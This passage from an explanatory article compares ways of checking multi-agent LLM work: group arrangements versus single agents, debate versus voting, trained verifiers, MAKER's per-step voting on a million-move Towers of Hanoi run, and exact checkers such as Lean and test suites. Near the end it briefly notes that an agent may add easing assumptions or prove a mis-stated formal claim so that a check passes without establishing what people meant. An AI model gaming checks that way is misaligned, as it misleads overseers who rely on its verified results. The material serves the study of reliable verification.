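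A second, more careful check of the flagged claims can also reduce the loss, and it covers only 67 claims instead of 1,000. If it correctly judges 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones, the two checks together stop about 16 false claims and 5 true ones. This assumes that the second checker's mistakes are independent of the first's, which is optimistic for two similar models.

### Groups and single agents on the same budget

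In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, tested whether groups of agents do better than one agent with similar resources. (A different Kim is the first author of the study of correlated errors.) They tested 260 combinations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five ways of organising agents, and six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair.

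Independent agents worked alone, and the software joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In centralised groups, an orchestrator divided the task and cross-checked the results. Decentralised agents debated, and hybrid groups had an orchestrator but also let workers message each other.

All the arrangements had the same instructions, tools and limit on total iterations, so each member of a group could run fewer iterations than an agent working alone. The researchers also report matching the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. The matching can't have covered all tokens, because centralised groups solved about as many tasks as single agents but had only a third as many successes per token.

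In the table, the last column is the failure rate divided by that of a single agent, calculated from the success rates.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Reported error amplification | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
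| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The reported amplification of 17.2 for independent agents is Kim and colleagues' measure of the extra work caused by failures of coordination, which they estimated from tokens in the agents' logs. It does not mean that the agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also measured failed tasks separately, and by that measure amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

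It is also unclear what the figure of 17.2 measures for independent agents, since they did not coordinate and the paper lists their rate of coordination failures as zero. Error amplification did not significantly predict performance by itself once the researchers accounted for other differences between the arrangements. The comparison of 17.2 with 4.4 is therefore weak evidence that a central checker stops errors.

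The results differed by task. Centralised groups solved 63.1% of the financial tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because several agents could study filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning test in Minecraft, where each step depends on the previous one, success fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 28.2% with a centralised group. In one example, three agents looked up a recipe, checked the inventory and crafted the item, although only the crafting was necessary.

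The orchestrator both divided the work and checked it, so neither result isolates the effect of checking. Much of the gain on the financial tasks probably came from searching in parallel.

Extra agents rarely helped once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This is the main result of the later journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). Its abstract does not mention the figures of 17.2 and 4.4. The threshold correctly predicted whether a group would help in 94% of the combinations on two software benchmarks, though the paper presents it as a practical rule, not a universal law. The threshold is consistent with the fact that a better agent makes fewer errors for the others to catch, while coordination still takes about as much compute.

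### More attempts or longer reasoning

Developers could also use the compute meant for checking to attempt the task more times. In self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times and the software takes the most common answer. The attempts don't influence one another, so self-consistency is a useful baseline for both debate and verification.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of groups of agents, including the one by Kim and colleagues. In 123 comparisons, a group had beaten a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these its lead disappeared when the baseline was a vote among several independent answers.

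For example, in one of the nine studies, on average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a group of five agents that debated was right 71.5% of the time. But a simple vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time.

Across eight of the studies, groups of agents scored an average of 4.2 percentage points below repeated sampling or a budget-matched baseline. In the ninth, which matched compute only roughly, they scored 2.0 points above it. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of such groups, so the average may make groups look worse than they usually are.

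Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. Debate used 19,571 tokens per question and was right 56.7% of the time, while a vote among 16 answers used 13,982 tokens and was right 58.1% of the time. The difference in accuracy is too small to favour either method. However, all five agents ended the debate with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Anyone who treats unanimous agreement as confirmation would therefore be misled much more often after a debate.

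Groups might have an advantage when each agent knows something different. In another test, five agents each received part of the evidence. Debate was right 18.2% of the time and voting only 1.0%, for about the same number of tokens. Both did worse than guessing among the four options, which would be right 25% of the time. A single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used only 777 tokens. Where possible, giving one agent all the evidence uses far fewer tokens than having several agents pool what they know.

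Longer reasoning is another alternative. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), single agents matched or beat groups on questions that combine several facts when both were allowed the same number of thinking tokens. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of this study, however, groups were only 0.7 points behind on average and led in 32 of 96 comparisons.

The Decoder describes experiments in which structured groups of agents did better than a single agent when researchers heavily corrupted the input text. Groups may therefore be more useful where agents have to filter out unreliable information, although the article does not give the size of the advantage.

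### Verifying answers compared with voting

These comparisons mostly concern debate. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested verification more directly. In their main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B generated solutions to school competition problems, and a version of the same model trained for verification checked them step by step. The software then chose the solution with the best average verdict.

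If S is the number of solutions and V the number of verifications for each one, the cost in units of one solution is

S × (1 + 2V),

because the researchers allowed each verification to be twice as long as a solution. With 32 verifications, a checked solution costs as much as 65 unchecked ones.

Singhi and colleagues found that verification matched the accuracy of voting with a quarter as many solutions. When they included the compute used for the verifications, however, verification needed eight times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

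Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so a verifier can still be worthwhile when the budget is large and the extra accuracy is valuable. The verifier also helped most on hard problems, where the correct answer may be rare among the attempts. The pattern held for several other models, but all are now outdated.

A newer comparison slightly favours the verifier. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tests a verifier that either certifies a solution or declines to. The verifier read and wrote about 116,000 tokens per problem, roughly as many as 19 attempts to solve it would use. Over three runs, it certified 105 answers, of which 92 (87.6%) were right. Voting among eight attempts accepted 35 answers, of which 29 (82.9%) were right. Voting would have come out ahead if two more of those 35 answers had been right, and its eight attempts matched only the number of tokens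 the verifier wrote, excluding those it read.

Verification can take less compute when the software uses it to decide whether to generate more answers. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a trained verifier scores two candidate answers, and the software generates more only if the verifier rejects both. With one model on a set of competition problems, this method was right 77% of the time and used 75% as many tokens as voting. Singhi and colleagues, by contrast, generated a fixed number of solutions and verifications even when the first solution was correct.

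More attempts can do harm if the verifier is unreliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains that a weak verifier may choose a confident wrong answer from a larger set of candidates. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) gives the same warning about searches in which a noisy verifier guides each step. The software picks the candidate with the highest score, and as the number of candidates grows, that score is increasingly likely to be a mistake by the verifier.

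There is less evidence on whether to use a stronger model for the work or for the checking. In a small test on web research, Kim and colleagues found that, for all three model families, centralised groups did better with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than the other way round. The orchestrator checked the results, so improving the original work seems to have helped more than improving the checker.

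### Step-by-step voting in MAKER

Voting can be very effective if the steps are small enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) presents MAKER, a system in which separate agents vote on every step of a task.

The test task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. An agent that gets each move right 99% of the time would typically make a mistake within the first hundred or so.

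Each agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returns the next move and the resulting position. The software sends the same input to more agents until one answer leads every other by k votes, then passes the winning position to the next step.

To calculate the chance of success, suppose that only one wrong answer competes with the right one and that each vote is right with probability p. Voting ends when either answer leads by k votes.

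Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong answer now wins. The original sequence has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. This is true of every winning sequence, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p / (1 − p))^k to 1. As a probability, that is

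1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

If the task has s steps, all of them have to succeed. With independent errors, the chance of this is

[1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)]^s.

Suppose p is 99% and s is a million. With k = 2, the vote fails on about one step in 9,800, so the system has practically no chance of finishing without an error. With k = 3, it fails on about one step in 970,000, and the chance is 36%. With k = 4, it fails on about one step in 96 million, and the chance is 99%.

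This extra reliability takes little compute. The average number of votes per step is about k / (2p − 1), so going from k = 3 to k = 4 raises it from about 3.1 to 4.1. At this accuracy, each further vote of required lead allows about 99 times as many steps with the same chance of success. The necessary k so grows with the logarithm of s, and total compute grows in proportion to s × log s. The votes on each step can run at the same time, so the delay grows only in proportion to s.

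In the reported run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini with k = 3 and solved all 1,048,575 steps without an error. Each step needed at least three answers, so the run took more than 3.1 million. The model got only about 1 in 1,000 ordinary-length answers wrong, so k = 3 was safer here than in the example with 99% accuracy.

The errors were not fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than expected by chance, and one step took 18 votes to settle. The software discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which removed some of these shared errors. But correlated errors, which also limit panels of reviewers, could still make the system fail. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one on even one step, extra votes make failure more likely.

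Before the MAKER run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated what it would cost in total with several models. GPT-4.1-mini was the cheapest commercial choice, although o3-mini made fewer errors. They calculated that a more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake and needed only one vote per step. For simple steps like these, checking a cheap model's work cost less than using a stronger model.

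The steps have to be small because two answers count as the same only if they match exactly. If one agent had to make m moves at a time, the chance that its whole answer was right would be p^m, and the expected cost would rise by a factor of roughly

1 / p^(m − 1).

At 99% accuracy per move, giving each agent 100 moves would multiply the compute needed by about 2.7, and giving it 1,000 would multiply it by about 23,000.

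The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every move has one correct answer under the chosen strategy, the position contains everything the next agent needs, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Two accurate summaries of a market report would rarely use the same words, so the software could not count them as votes for the same answer. A language model could judge whether they agree in meaning, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, but its mistakes would affect the vote.

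### Exact checkers

An exact checker applies fixed rules to the answer, so its result doesn't depend on how many agents agree. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules.

An exact checker makes it practical to generate many attempts even when most are wrong. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 5% chance of being correct. After 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 99.4%, and an exact checker will identify it. If a language model checks the proofs instead, and it accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones, only about half of the proofs it accepts will be correct. Voting might also fail, because a particular mistake could be more common than the correct answer.

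Exact checking also makes revision safer. Suppose a reviser corrects a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a correct one with probability d. If x is the share of answers that are already correct, a round of revision raises accuracy only when

(1 − x) × a > x × d.

If revision corrects 30% of wrong answers (a) and spoils 5% of correct ones (d), it helps only when fewer than 86% of the answers are correct to begin with. If 90% were correct, revision would correct 3% of all answers and spoil 4.5%.

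Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds a verifier that decides which revisions to accept. If it accepts a share g of the good revisions and a share e of the bad ones, the condition becomes

(1 − x) × a × g > x × d × e.

In the example, a verifier that accepts 90% of the good revisions makes the round worthwhile if it accepts fewer than 60% of the bad ones. An exact checker that never accepts a bad revision has e = 0, so revision can't lower accuracy, however good the agents already were.

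This means that a proof's soundness doesn't depend on the reliability of the agents that found it. Even if they passed many false claims to one another, the final proof still has to satisfy the same rules. Any agent that receives it can rerun the check instead of trusting the sender. But the check doesn't cover the agents' other messages, so a false note that some approach can't work may still waste a great deal of effort.

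A test suite gives weaker assurance than a proof because it covers only the inputs that someone chose. The tests can also be wrong, as some of the planner's tests were in the VERIMAP study.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant to prove. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If an agent has to prove that a company's income always covers its spending, and uses natural numbers to write this as "income minus spending is never less than zero", Lean will accept a proof for every company, including those that spend more than they earn.

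A definition can cause the same problem if it leaves out a case or wrongly includes one. An agent may also add an assumption that makes the problem easier, and if its assumptions contradict each other, it can prove anything from them. Lean can list the axioms a proof relies on, but someone has to decide whether they are acceptable and whether the agent's plain-language explanation matches what it proved. Reading the formal statement and its definitions is a good use of a person's time because it usually takes much less work than reading the proof.

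Most claims that agents exchange have no exact checker. In the Norvik example, a short program can check the percentage and compare the sales figures with a database of company accounts, if one exists and is correct. But checking the claim about what caused the increase still requires evidence and judgment.
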